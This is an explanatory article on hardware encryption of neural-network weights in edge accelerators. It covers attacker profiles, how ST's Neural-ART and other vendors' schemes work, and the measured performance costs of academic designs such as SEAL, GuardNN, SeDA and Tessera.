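# Hardware encryption of neural networks on edge devices, and whether it can be combined with software protection

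## What needs protecting on an edge device, and from whom?

Hardware encryption of a neural network keeps a trained model secret from whoever holds the device that runs it. The device stores the model in scrambled form, and circuits inside the chip unscramble it when the model runs. This matters because companies now ship models inside edge devices, such as cameras, phones, vehicles and sensors, which run a model where the data is produced. A company can also try to protect its model with software alone, by altering the model or the program around it so that a copy is hard to read or reuse. Whether it makes sense to use both depends on who is after the model and what they want to achieve.

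Inference means running a trained model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for edge devices: a developer trains the model elsewhere, possibly on a large server, compresses it, and sends it to devices with little computing power, memory or battery to spare. Local inference gives faster answers and keeps the user's data on the device. It also gives the customer a device that contains the whole model, whereas a cloud service sends only answers.

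### Weights and accelerators

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero. Training sets the weights. NVIDIA's *NVDLA Primer*, which documents an open accelerator design, explains that they then stay constant from one run to the next while the input varies. Someone who has the weights and the architecture (the plan of how the layers connect) can run the model on any suitable computer.

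An accelerator, often called an NPU for "neural processing unit", is a processor that does these multiplications and additions in bulk. *eIQ Neutron* (Bamberg, Minnella and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the chipmaker NXP's commercial accelerator of the same name that has four cores, each with sixteen arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies two lists of sixteen numbers and sums the products in a single clock cycle, so the accelerator does 1,024 multiplications per cycle, or about a trillion a second.

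On an accelerator, arithmetic takes less energy than fetching data from main memory. According to *TESSERA* (2026), a paper on simulating accelerators, fetching one byte from main memory takes 40 to 200 picojoules, compared with about 5 from memory on the chip. Designers therefore put a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, typically 256 KB to 2 MB for each of the repeated blocks that make up an accelerator. Most models do not fit in it. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million weights, and even at one byte each they take up roughly fifty times the space of the largest on-chip buffer (512 KB) in NVIDIA's sample configurations for that model. So the accelerator loads the weights from main memory piece by piece, overwrites each piece with the next, and repeats this for every image. This constant traffic is a large part of why weights are hard to hide.

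### The path of one weight

Before a trained model ships, a compiler converts its weights to the accelerator's own format, usually rounding them to a lower precision. For example, if the whole numbers from −127 to 127 represent the range from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47. The compiler writes the millions of converted weights into a file that NVIDIA calls a "loadable", which is stored in the device's flash storage.

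When an application needs the model, driver software copies the file into main memory. On many edge devices the accelerator has no large memory of its own; NVIDIA recommends that its accelerator design share the system's main memory with the central processor and other peripherals. A data mover then copies a block of weights, including ours, into the on-chip memory. A multiplier then multiplies our weight, 47, by a value computed from, say, a patch of a camera image, and the product is added to a running sum.

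In an unprotected device, the weight is plaintext in flash, in main memory, on the wires between main memory and the accelerator, in on-chip memory and in the multiplier. The compiled format hides very little, because NVIDIA standardised the loadable so that any compliant software could read it, including an attacker's.

Encrypting only the stored file leaves the model exposed when it runs. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that a device that decrypts its model to run it ends up with two copies, ciphertext in flash and plaintext in working memory. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of on-device model theft, note that attackers who search a device's memory rely on this plaintext copy. Encrypting the file several times does not prevent this, because the application must still load a usable copy at some point.

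*Tessera* (Naskar, 2026), a design unrelated to the simulation paper of the same name, tested how exposed weights are once they are loaded for the accelerator on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA board on which the processor and accelerator share main memory. An attacker with full administrator rights, using no software flaw, recovered every byte of the weights of two image classifiers and a small language model. This contradicts the assumption that other software on the same device can't reach weights loaded for the accelerator. The test was one experiment on one development board, and on a locked-down phone an attacker would first have to gain administrator rights. But the result follows from the shared memory and doesn't seem peculiar to the three models.

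### Why owners care

The most obvious concern is that someone will copy the model. Nayan and colleagues write that a leaked model gives away the research and development its owner paid for, and that a competitor can use it immediately. Most defensive research seems to start from this concern. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and found that half of the proposed defences address theft of intellectual property, compared with only about a quarter of the attack papers.

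Roughly a third of the attack papers in that review concern adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer, such as a road sign with a sticker that makes a vehicle misread it. Stealing a model makes these attacks easier, because a person who has the weights can calculate how each part of an input affects the answer, whereas a person without them has to guess or experiment. Even knowing which public model a developer fine-tuned to make the app's own helps. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) reports tests of eleven methods of building adversarial examples on ten models taken from Android apps. Inputs built with knowledge of the public model succeeded 23% of the time on average. Inputs built on unrelated models succeeded 7% of the time, and never worked against six of the ten models. Ten models is a small sample, but knowing the public model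 led to equal or better results in 99% of the 110 combinations of model and method.

A vendor normally ships the same model to every customer, so an attacker who opens one device learns the weights and any built-in defences of all the others. An input that fools that device will also fool the rest of the fleet. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a defence in which the vendor gives each device its own altered version of an original image classifier. An attacker who knew the original fooled the devices 80% of the time, while one who knew only a single device's version fooled the others 46% of the time. Variation clearly helps, but 46% is still a high success rate for an attacker who only had to buy one unit.

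### Four attackers

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a 2026 paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory by Oesch, Weber and colleagues, sorts attackers into four profiles by the access they have. The right-hand column below applies these profiles to the path a weight takes through an unprotected device.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | What lies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Query access (A1) | Choose inputs, such as what a camera sees, and observe the outputs the device gives by design | Answers only |
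| Software control (A2) | Control an application, the operating system or a driver outside the trusted part of the device | Weights in storage and main memory |
| Device capture (A3) | Hold the device, read its storage, use debug interfaces, measure power use or electromagnetic emissions, attempt limited fault injection | Weights in storage, plus whatever the running chip leaks |
| Laboratory access (A4) | Also open the chip's package and probe its internal wiring | Potentially the on-chip memory and the circuits themselves |

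In the table, fault injection means disturbing a chip, for instance through its power supply, to cause an error the attacker can exploit. The measurements of power and emissions use a side channel, which is information that leaks through timing, power use, electromagnetic emission or memory traffic. A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it multiplies, so someone with the right instruments may be able to infer weights without reading them from memory.

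Oesch and colleagues warn against ranking the profiles from weakest to strongest and assuming that a defence good enough for device capture must also withstand software control. Some fault attacks need no physical contact. CLKSCREW and Plundervolt induced faults through the processor's own power-management controls, and broke protected regions in Arm and Intel processors respectively. Conversely, a thief with a stolen camera does not automatically control the software in its protected region, and may not control any of its software.

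For the same reason, they argue, a security claim means little unless it specifies how many queries or measurements the attacker can make, how much time and equipment they have, and how many devices they can capture. Naskar's threat model doesn't match any single profile. Naskar assumes the attacker controls the whole operating system and has physical access to the memory chips, but excludes fault injection, side-channel measurement of the decryption circuit and any opening of the chip. The model therefore covers software control, part of device capture and none of the laboratory attacks. The Oak Ridge profiles also exclude a compromised supply chain and stolen signing keys, which are treated as separate scenarios.

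### Three things an attacker can come away with

People often say that someone "stole" or "extracted" a model without saying what that person obtained. Oesch and colleagues distinguish three outcomes, and much of the disagreement over whether a protection works arises because writers have different outcomes in mind.

An attacker who copies the encrypted file gains little from that alone, provided that the key stays secret and no other device will accept the copy.

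The worst case for the owner is that an attacker recovers usable weights and can then run the model anywhere, adapt it to other purposes and study it at leisure for weaknesses.

An attacker may also build a surrogate model without accessing the weights. A surrogate is a copy that behaves like the original but need not have the same weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the method as querying a deployed model repeatedly and using its outputs to build the copy. The surrogate may be only approximate, but encrypting the weights does nothing to prevent this attack, because the attacker uses only the outputs the device gives in normal use.

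Samsung's Knox ML Model Protection, an Android phone feature introduced in 2021 and discontinued with Android 15, protected the model file, the usable weights and the model's behaviour in different ways. According to Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, developers could publish the encrypted file openly without exposing the model, but an app on the developer's approved list could still attack the model through queries. The system decrypted the weights and passed them to the phone's accelerators, where data could survive for some time after the session ended. Protecting the weights therefore depended on Samsung's software, and preventing someone from building a surrogate model depended on the approved apps not misusing their access.

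### Encryption, isolation and obfuscation

Defences against these outcomes use three basic techniques, and each makes its own bet about the attacker.

Encryption uses a secret key to transform the weights into data that is useless to anyone without the key. Apple has offered it to app developers since 2020 through Core ML, its software for running models on iPhones and other Apple devices, and Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* still documents the feature. Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) explains that the model stays encrypted in the file system and that the decrypted version exists only in memory. This works only if an attacker who gets the file can't also get the key or read memory while the model runs. That is a reasonable assumption about someone who unpacks a downloaded app, but a poor one about an attacker who controls the operating system. Hardware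 weight encryption aims to protect against the second kind of attacker by moving the decryption inside the chip.

Isolation leaves the weights in plaintext and restricts who can reach them. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a region of a processor that hardware separates from the rest of the system, including the operating system. Arm's TrustZone is the usual example on phones and small devices, and the research system DarkneTZ used it to run selected layers of a network where other software could not see them. A device with a TEE can also be required to supply attestation, signed evidence of which hardware and software it is running, before it receives the model or its key. This approach assumes that the attacker works through software and that the hardware barrier holds. Oesch and colleagues state that TEEs provide no isolation against physics-based attacks. Weights also lose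 the TEE's protection if they leave it for an outside accelerator.

Obfuscation changes a model's form so that it is hard to read or reuse while it still gives the same answers. The simplest version relies on a symmetry of ReLU. Suppose one unit multiplies its input by 0.37 and the next layer multiplies the unit's output by 0.8. Doubling the 0.37 to 0.74 and halving the 0.8 to 0.4 leaves the final result as it was, because ReLU passes a positive scaling straight through. Reordering the units in a layer is equally harmless if the next layer reorders its weights to match. For a layer h = ReLU(Wx + b) that feeds z = Vh + c, the altered weights are

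W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹,

where the matrix P shuffles the units and the diagonal matrix D scales each one by a positive factor. Oesch and colleagues suggest drawing a fresh P and D each time the device starts, or even for every inference. Side-channel attackers usually average many measurements of the same computation, and the averaging gets harder if the numbers keep changing.

Obfuscation relies on the attacker being unable to undo the alteration to the weights, even though they can see the altered weights. Even if they cannot undo it, the altered network computes the same function as the original, so it is just as easy to fool and to imitate through queries. An attacker who copies the complete altered model can also run it, so obfuscation stops outright copying only if some part that the model needs stays on the device.

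## How does an accelerator run a model whose weights are encrypted?

An ordinary accelerator can't multiply by an encrypted weight, so a circuit or program has to decrypt each weight before it reaches the multipliers. The later this happens, the fewer places hold a plaintext copy. In a chip with hardware weight encryption, the circuits that fetch the weights for the accelerator also decrypt them. One commercial example is Neural-ART, the accelerator in STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 microcontroller (a small single-chip computer for embedded devices). The company's developer guide, *ST Neural-ART NPU*, gives enough detail to follow the weights from the compiler to the multiplier.

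### Inside the Neural-ART accelerator

The STM32N6 combines the accelerator with an Arm Cortex-M55 processor, which runs the application. According to STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU concepts*, the accelerator has four convolution units, each able to do up to 72 multiplications of eight-bit numbers per clock cycle. Ten stream engines move data between memory and these units, each either reading from memory or writing to it. The chip has about 4 MB of its own memory, and the weights of larger models are in external flash, a separate chip on the same circuit board.

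Most models are too big for the accelerator to run in one go, so the compiler splits them into steps that ST calls epochs. In a typical epoch, the accelerator links some of its units into a chain, while some stream engines feed data in and others write the results back to memory. The accelerator keeps nothing between epochs, so activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, leave it and come back many times in a single run, while the weights only need to enter it.

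STMicroelectronics (ST) put the encryption circuits in the two bus interfaces that connect the stream engines to memory. The cipher uses Keccak-p[200], a smaller version of the scrambling function in the SHA-3 hash standard. It scrambles data in repeated rounds, and more rounds generally make a cipher harder to break but slower. The chip also has a general-purpose engine for encrypting memory, but ST considers it unsuitable for the accelerator because of its delay and block size.

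### Getting encrypted weights onto the device

The developer compiles the model with an option that turns on weight encryption. The compiler then treats every memory region that holds weights or other parameters as encrypted, and adds code that makes the stream engines decrypt those regions as they read them. It writes the weights to a plaintext file, along with a description of where each region will sit in the device's memory, and doesn't encrypt anything itself.

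STMicroelectronics' tools encrypt the weights on an STM32N6 board connected to the developer's computer. ST's *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU* describes this process for a small model that recognises handwritten digits. The computer sends the board a key and the plaintext weights in 4 KB pieces, each with its final storage address. The accelerator encrypts each piece, and the board sends it back. The computer reassembles the encrypted file, which can then be written to the finished device's flash.

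Encrypting the digit model's roughly 20 KB of weights took 0.2 seconds. At that rate, the 25 million one-byte weights of ResNet-50 would take a little over four minutes, which is slow but tolerable if the developer does it only once per model. Once may be enough, because none of the cipher inputs STMicroelectronics lists is specific to one chip. A file encrypted on one board should work on any other STM32N6 that holds the same key and stores the weights at the same addresses.

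This step needs to happen somewhere the model's owner controls, because the key and the plaintext weights cross the cable to the board and the script leaves a plaintext backup of the weights on the computer. A company that outsources assembly could encrypt its model first and give the factory only the encrypted file, but someone would still have to put the key on the finished devices.

Encrypting data for external flash is also awkward because the stream engines can't write to that flash directly. STMicroelectronics describes a workaround that temporarily stores the plaintext in flash, where anyone who reads it during that time gets the weights. The firmware ST supplies avoids this by sending the encrypted output to the accelerator's 256 KB cache.

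### Loading the keys and running the model

Each time the device starts, a trusted application writes the key into the bus interfaces before the accelerator runs its first epoch. Each interface has room for two 128-bit keys. Five stream engines use one interface and five use the other, so ST advises loading the same key into both so that an engine on one interface can decrypt what an engine on the other encrypted.

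The key is only one of the inputs to the cipher. The table compares what the hardware accepts with what ST's current software uses.

| Input | What the hardware accepts | What the software uses |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Either of two 128-bit keys per interface | The first key, with a value the application supplies |
| Address | Where the data is stored | The same |
| Rounds | 9 or 12 | 12 |
| Salt, an extra number mixed into the encryption | A value the programmer picks | 0 |
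| Salt increment | How much data to encrypt before the salt goes up by one | 0, so the salt never changes |

STMicroelectronics recommends keeping every input except the address as secret as possible. But its published software fixes the salt and the number of rounds, so anyone who reads the documentation knows them, and in practice the secrecy of the weights depends on the key. STMicroelectronics describes 12 rounds as a compromise between security and latency. The guides list the cipher's inputs but not its full construction, so readers can't judge from them how much security margin 12 rounds leaves.

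When the model runs, a stream engine requests a block of weights, and the ciphertext travels from the external flash to the chip. The bus interface decrypts the block as it arrives and passes plaintext weights to the convolution units. Someone who reads the flash or taps the wires between the two chips gets only ciphertext. The weights are plaintext inside the accelerator, but STMicroelectronics states that there is no easy way to access them there and no debugging feature that allows it. This description comes from the manufacturer, and the guide cites no tests by anyone trying to defeat the protection.

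Decryption adds only three or four clock cycles of latency. The digit model took 0.241 milliseconds per image, or about 241,000 cycles with the accelerator running at 1 GHz, and it had 16 epochs. If all ten stream engines started an encrypted transfer in every epoch, and each transfer lost four cycles, the total delay would be 640 cycles, or less than 0.3% of the running time. This estimate assumes that the delay occurs once per transfer and that the cipher then keeps pace with the data. It leaves out any extra epochs that encryption makes necessary, and ST's example includes no run without encryption to check it against.

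### Why moved weights are useless

Two properties of ST's cipher matter for security. Its output depends on the address where the data is stored, and applying it twice with the same inputs returns the original data. A generic toy cipher, which is not ST's algorithm, shows how a design can have both properties.

The toy cipher turns a secret key and an address into a byte of random-looking data, called the keystream. It then combines the keystream with the weight using XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If w is the weight, a is the address and s(a) is the keystream byte for that address, then the stored byte c is

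c = w ⊕ s(a), and w = c ⊕ s(a).

Suppose a weight is 42, or 0x2A in hexadecimal, and the keystream at its address is 0x5C. In binary, 0010 1010 XOR 0101 1100 is 0111 0110, so the flash stores 0x76. When the accelerator reads the weight, it XORs 0x76 with the same keystream and gets back 0x2A.

Suppose someone copies the stored byte to another address, where the keystream is 0x91. The accelerator computes 0x76 XOR 0x91 = 0xE7, which as a signed eight-bit number is −25 instead of 42. If the same thing happens to every weight, the model's answers are meaningless.

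Making the keystream depend on the address also hides patterns in the weights. Many networks have a large number of zero weights. If the toy cipher used the keystream 0x5C everywhere, every zero would appear in flash as 0x5C, and someone reading the flash could locate the zeros and work out the keystream. With a different keystream at each address, the zeros look like any other weights.

Encryption that depends on the address doesn't tie a model to one device, because every device of the same design has the same addresses. Someone who copies the whole flash chip to the same addresses on a second device gets a working model if that device holds the same key. The toy cipher also can't detect changes to the data. The accelerator would calculate with −25 instead of 42, and only a separate integrity check would catch the error. A new version of the model at the same address would also be encrypted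 with the same keystream unless something else changed, which is one reason ciphers take a salt or a counter. ST's software fixes the salt at zero, so a developer who uses it unmodified can vary only the key.

The self-inverse property saves hardware, because one circuit can both encrypt and decrypt. It also means that any software allowed to encrypt with the loaded key can decrypt with it. The security of the weights therefore depends on which software can control the stream engines, as well as on who knows the key. According to STMicroelectronics, the accelerator doesn't support Arm's TrustZone. The STM32N6 instead assigns hardware and memory to numbered compartments, and filters around the accelerator restrict what can control it and which memory it can reach. The encryption guide leaves setting up this isolation to the developer.

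### What ST's tools leave in plaintext

The hardware could encrypt activations as well as weights, but ST's tools don't support this. For small models, unencrypted activations may not matter much against someone tapping the external wires. The digit model's activations take up only 4 KB, and the compiler put them in on-chip memory while the weights stayed in external flash. A larger network may also need external memory for its activations, which would then cross the circuit board unencrypted.

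The model's structure also remains readable. The compiler turns the network into program code that lists the epochs, the settings of each processing unit and the addresses of the data. It can also pack the instructions for many epochs into a single file that the accelerator reads by itself, but ST's tools can't encrypt that file either. Unless something else protects the firmware, someone who obtains it can learn a good deal about the type and size of each layer without knowing any of the weights.

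Layers that run in software are a more serious exception. The accelerator works only with whole numbers and supports a limited set of operations, so the compiler assigns everything else to the main processor. Because the main processor can't decrypt the weights, the compiler adds extra epochs in which the accelerator decrypts them and writes them into working memory for the processor to read. These weights are briefly in plaintext in memory, which contradicts STMicroelectronics' general statement that decrypted data never leaves the accelerator. The model also needs more memory to run.

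How much this exposes depends on the model. In the digit example, one of the 16 epochs runs in software. It is a softmax, which turns the network's final scores into probabilities and has no trained weights to reveal. A network with a large floating-point layer would expose much more, because the accelerator has no floating-point hardware and the processor would need all of that layer's weights in plaintext. The compiler's report lists which epochs run in software, so a developer can check before shipping.

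Some of the parameters that configure the processing units can also slow the model down significantly if they have to be decrypted for the software, so STMicroelectronics recommends leaving them unencrypted when speed matters.

Finally, the guide treats key provisioning and management as out of scope. ST's validation project, the sample program developers use to test a model on a board, comes with a default key, which the documentation prints. The guide presents this key as a convenience for testing. If a product kept it, anyone with the documentation and an STM32N6 board could decrypt the weights stored in flash.

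### What other chipmakers document

NXP's flash encryption protects whatever is stored in the encrypted flash, including a model. NXP lists several circuits that decrypt external or internal flash on the fly, so that the processor can run a program directly from encrypted storage. NXP's *Encrypted XIP and MCUboot* describes one that uses the AES cipher and another that uses PRINCE, a cipher built for low delay. For the AES version, NXP recommends a key that it sets in the factory and that differs on every chip, so a copied flash image won't run on another device. Zephyr Project's *TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers on NXP Neutron*, a sample for several NXP chips with the Neutron accelerator, builds the model into the application itself. On a chip with such a circuit, a model stored this way would be encrypted along with the rest of the program. The weights would be decrypted as they are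 read from flash, before they reach the accelerator, so any software allowed to read that part of flash would get the weights in plaintext. NXP addresses imitation through queries separately, in its *Security for Machine Learning Package* (2025), which calls it model cloning and also covers adversarial attacks and the reconstruction of training data from a model.

Qualcomm's *Model IP* covers the Cloud AI 100, an accelerator card that plugs into a host computer, not the company's phone chips. The plaintext first appears in the card's own memory. Qualcomm assumes that the host computer is untrusted. The model's owner encrypts the compiled model with a 128-bit AES key on a separate, trusted machine. The card produces a public key for the current session and sends it to the owner in an attestation report. The owner encrypts the AES key with this public key, so only that card can recover the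 AES key. If the card restarts, the owner has to encrypt the AES key again for the new session, but can keep the encrypted model.

Qualcomm's card decrypts the model before running it, whereas ST's accelerator decrypts weights every time it fetches them. The decryption delay on Qualcomm's card therefore comes during loading. Qualcomm warns that encrypted models take longer to load, that large ones may exceed the default time limits, and that decryption was slow in the first release. The whole plaintext model also stays in the card's memory while it is in use, so only the difficulty of reading that memory protects the model from someone with physical access to the card.

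Apple's Core ML decrypts the model when an app loads it, and the plaintext first appears in the device's memory. The developer uses Apple's development software to have Apple's servers create a key, and the servers keep a copy. The developer then adds a project setting so that Apple's tools encrypt the model each time they build the app. The first time the app loads the model, the phone needs a network connection because the operating system fetches the key from Apple. Apple explained when it introduced the feature that the system then stores the key securely and doesn't need to fetch it again. The developer doesn't have to write code to handle the key or decrypt the model.

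Rockchip makes processors for many kinds of devices. Its *RKNN SDK User Guide* (2024) explains that its conversion software can encrypt an entire model, with a choice of encryption levels. *rknn toolkit2*, a guide from Bit-Brick, which sells boards with Rockchip chips, adds that the accelerator's driver decrypts the model, so an application loads it like any other. A driver is software on the main processor, which suggests that the plaintext first appears in main memory. Rockchip's guide also supports this reading, because it says the accelerator on the RK3588 chip can use up to 956 KB of on-chip memory, but for intermediate results, not weights. If this reading is right, Rockchip's encryption protects the model file but not the running model, much like the file encryption in Intel's OpenVINO software.

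Synaptics encrypts more of the model than ST does. According to Synaptics' *Conversion Metafile*, its conversion software encrypts and signs the model so that outsiders can't read the weights or structure and the device can check that the model is authentic. This works only for models that run on the accelerator. Developers can also require a model's inputs to be in secure memory, and by default the outputs must then be in secure memory too. This also protects the user's data, such as a camera image. *Conversion Metafile* doesn't specify where the chip decrypts the weights, so it is unclear whether the plaintext first appears in secure memory or only inside the accelerator.

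## What does encrypting an accelerator's memory cost?

Decryption adds only three or four clock cycles to each memory access on STMicroelectronics' chip. Academic studies of other designs report slowdowns from under 1% to more than 50%. The difference depends mostly on whether the decryption circuit can keep up with the memory and how much extra data the chip must fetch to decrypt safely and detect tampering.

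### When the memory is faster than the cipher

Encrypting memory slows an ordinary processor by about 5%, according to *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020). The slowdown is small because a hardware engine for AES, the standard cipher, processes about 8 GB per second on average, and an ordinary processor's memory delivers roughly 6 to 26 GB per second. Graphics processors, which also run neural networks, can read more than 160 GB per second. The graphics card modelled in the paper has six memory controllers, and with one engine in each it could decrypt 48 GB per second, less than a third of what its memory could supply.

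Suppose a smaller chip has a memory bus that carries 16 GB per second and a single engine that decrypts 8 GB per second. Every weight has to pass through the engine, so ResNet-50's 25 MB of weights take 3.1 milliseconds to load instead of 1.6. If the chip loads weights while it computes, and the arithmetic for one image takes 5 milliseconds, decryption doesn't slow it down. If the arithmetic takes only 1 millisecond, the chip spends most of its time waiting for weights, and each image takes twice as long as it would without encryption.

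A second engine would remove this bottleneck, but it would take up chip area and use more power. Zuo and colleagues estimated that each engine needs more than a square millimetre of chip and hundreds or thousands of milliwatts, and called adding more of them "ruinously costly". Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), by contrast, calculated in *GuardNN* that 344 tiny AES engines could keep up with the memory of Google's first TPU, a data-centre accelerator, while adding 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power use. Naskar projects that an engine in *Tessera*, the design for chips with shared memory, would take up 0.04 square millimetres and use 90 milliwatts to handle 22.4 GB per second.

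The lower estimates are calculated from published circuits and have not been measured in a finished accelerator, but they still look like the better guide. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, list an AES circuit of about 79,000 logic gates that processes 16 bytes per clock cycle, and Naskar assumed a similar size. At 1 GHz that circuit would handle 16 GB per second, while the Samsung phone accelerator that Xuan and colleagues simulated reads only 10 GB per second. The large gap that Zuo and colleagues found seems to be mainly a problem with graphics cards.

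### Counters, tags and freshness

A fast engine can still delay each individual access, because AES takes several steps to process a block. Counter mode hides most of this delay. It works like the toy cipher described earlier, except that AES produces the keystream and a version number goes in with the address:

C = P ⊕ AES_K(PA ‖ VN), and P = C ⊕ AES_K(PA ‖ VN).

Here P is a 16-byte block of plaintext, C is its ciphertext, K is the secret key, PA is the block's address in memory, and VN is a version number that increases each time the chip writes to that address. The symbol ‖ joins two numbers end to end. The AES output is called a one-time pad because the chip must never use it for two different pieces of data.

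The chip knows the address and version number before the data arrives. As *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) explains, it can therefore compute the pad while the memory fetches the block, leaving only the XOR to do afterwards. If the chip applied AES directly to the data, it would have to wait for the data first. Naskar timed the pad computation and the memory fetch on three machines, using AES in software as a stand-in for a hardware engine. Computing the pad for 64 bytes took 4 to 17 nanoseconds, and a memory fetch took 39 to 72. In Naskar's model, decrypting only after the data arrives would cut one Jetson board's memory throughput to 72% of its maximum. That probably overstates the loss for an engine that can work on several blocks at once.

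The version number changes the pad each time a block of memory is overwritten. If two versions of a block used the same pad, anyone who saw both ciphertexts could XOR them and learn how the plaintexts differ. Processors keep a version number for every block, usually in main memory because there are too many to hold on the chip, so they have to fetch the number as well as the data. In Zuo and colleagues' simulations, the version numbers increased memory accesses by 31% to 35%.

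Like the toy cipher, counter mode doesn't detect tampering. If an attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the decrypted weight flips. The usual protection is an integrity tag, or message authentication code, which is a short value the chip computes from the block, its address, its version number and a secret key. When the chip reads the block back, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory traffic.

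Tags alone don't stop an attacker from saving an old block with its tag and version number and later putting all three back, because the check would still succeed. Protection against this replay is called freshness. Processors usually achieve it with a tree, in which each level verifies the level below and the topmost value, the root, never leaves the chip. Lee, Na and colleagues calculate in *Tunable Memory Protection for Secure Neural Processing Units* that a tree covering 4 GB of memory has six levels. The chip caches parts of the tree, but it has to make extra trips to memory when it needs a part that isn't in the cache.

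For the 25 MB of ResNet-50, this method would need about 390,000 tags, or 3.1 MB. Version numbers of seven bytes each would take another 2.7 MB, before counting the tree.

An owner who only wants to keep the weights secret may not need integrity checks. Hua and colleagues point out that processors need them even for secrecy, because an attacker who alters a trusted program could make it print its secrets. GuardNN's accelerator, by contrast, has no instruction that outputs secret data unencrypted, so tampering produces wrong answers but doesn't reveal the weights. Wrong answers can still be the attacker's aim, for example if the model steers a vehicle. Tessera has no integrity tags, which Naskar describes as the most important gap to close before building a product from it.

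### Why neural networks need less bookkeeping

A processor has to track versions because it can't predict what a program will write next. An accelerator follows a schedule the compiler fixed before the model ran, and the weights don't change during inference. All blocks of weights can therefore share one version number, which the chip doesn't need to store in main memory or protect with a tree. That number has to change when the vendor updates the model under the same key, and GuardNN keeps a counter on the chip for this.

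Activations change, but in a regular way. GuardNN's accelerator counts how many inputs it has received and how many times it has written activations for the current input, and builds the version number from the two counts. If an attacker put an old block back into memory, its tag would have been computed with an old version number, so the accelerator would detect the replay without needing an integrity tree.

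Each tag can also cover more data, because accelerators move weights in large pieces. One 8-byte tag per 512 bytes adds only 1.6% to traffic. A design can even combine the tags of a whole layer into one, which would leave ResNet-50 with a few hundred bytes of tags, small enough to keep on the chip. The chip then can't complete the check for tampering until it has read the whole layer, so it should hold back its results until then.

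Lee and colleagues simulated an edge accelerator with 256 arithmetic units running 14 networks. Protection copied from processors lengthened the running time by 21.5%, and their changes reduced this to 5.1%. The biggest saving came from building a tree only over the memory that the accelerator uses, followed by matching the block size to each network. Treating weights as read-only reduced the running time by 0.5%, so fixing the weights' version number saves little time in a design that keeps its counters and tree.

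### The designs and their measured costs

The problem first became clear with SEAL, a 2020 design by Zuo and colleagues, who simulated an NVIDIA GTX 480 graphics card with the kind of memory encryption used in processors. The number of instructions completed per clock cycle fell by 45% to 54% for matrix multiplication and by 30% to 38% for three complete image classifiers. SEAL reduced the loss to between 5% and 7% by leaving half of the weights unencrypted and storing each counter beside its data, so that one fetch retrieves both. Storing them together requires an extra chip on the memory module, as error-correcting memory does. SEAL has no integrity checks.

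GuardNN, from the same year, was the first of these designs with a working prototype. Hua and colleagues added encryption to an open-source accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Across eight configurations, four image classifiers ran at most 3.1% slower than on the same accelerator without encryption. Most of that slowdown occurred because the three AES engines ran out of capacity, and adding a fourth cut the maximum to 1.9%. Each engine added 8.2% to the prototype's main logic, so the extra area may matter more for a small accelerator than for a TPU.

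The prototype didn't check integrity. Hua and colleagues tested integrity checking only in simulation, where it increased memory traffic by 2.4%, compared with 35.3% for Intel's method for processors. Their paper gives the resulting slowdown as 1.05% in one place and as a factor of 1.05, or 5%, in another. The 1.05% figure is more consistent with a 2.4% increase in traffic.

In *SeDA*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a wider range of methods on models of Google's first TPU and the Samsung phone accelerator. The table shows the average results for the Samsung chip over 13 networks, compared with the same chip without protection. SGX is Intel's system for protected memory regions in processors, and MGX is another design by GuardNN's group that computes version numbers on the chip. The energy figures come from the 2026 co-design paper by Xuan and colleagues.

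| Method | Data covered by each tag | Slowdown | Extra energy for memory access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 64 bytes | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| SGX | 512 bytes | 5.8% | 22.9% |
| MGX | 64 bytes | 11.0% | 12.9% |
| MGX | 512 bytes | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| SeDA | A whole layer | Close to 0% | Under 1.6% |

The headline gain of about 12% in *SeDA* is over MGX with 64-byte blocks. Over MGX with 512-byte blocks, the possible gain on the edge chip was less than 3%, although the energy saving is still substantial. The 2026 paper has the same lead author and repeats the performance figures almost exactly, so it isn't independent confirmation.

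SeDA also tries to avoid adding encryption engines. It uses one AES engine and combines each output with the internal keys that AES derives from the main key to make several pads. In simulation, this kept area and power nearly constant as the required bandwidth grew. However, the scheme departs from standard counter mode and the paper's security argument is informal, so the savings are less certain than the timing results suggest.

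Naskar published Tessera in April 2026 to protect the weights exposed on the Jetson board. Tessera keeps only ciphertext in the shared memory and decrypts 64 bytes at a time on the way into the accelerator's own memory. Naskar projects that it would sustain 98.4% of the maximum memory bandwidth. In a simulation of 100,000 fetches with random timing variation, the decryption pad arrived late less than 0.1% of the time. The pad and memory timings are measurements, but the 98.4% figure is a calculation that ignores competition for the memory, and Naskar presents it as an upper bound.

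Naskar bases Tessera's largest claimed advantage on a comparison with an engine that must fetch a full 4 KB page to decrypt any part of it, which wastes up to 32 times the bandwidth on small pieces of a network. Zuo and colleagues describe processors as encrypting memory one short line at a time, so it isn't clear that real processors waste bandwidth this way. The claimed advantage therefore deserves less weight.

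GuardNN is the only full-encryption design among these that has run on a physical accelerator. The near-zero overheads of the others come from simulations and projections, though commercial chips such as the STM32N6 show that decrypting data on its way into an accelerator is practical.

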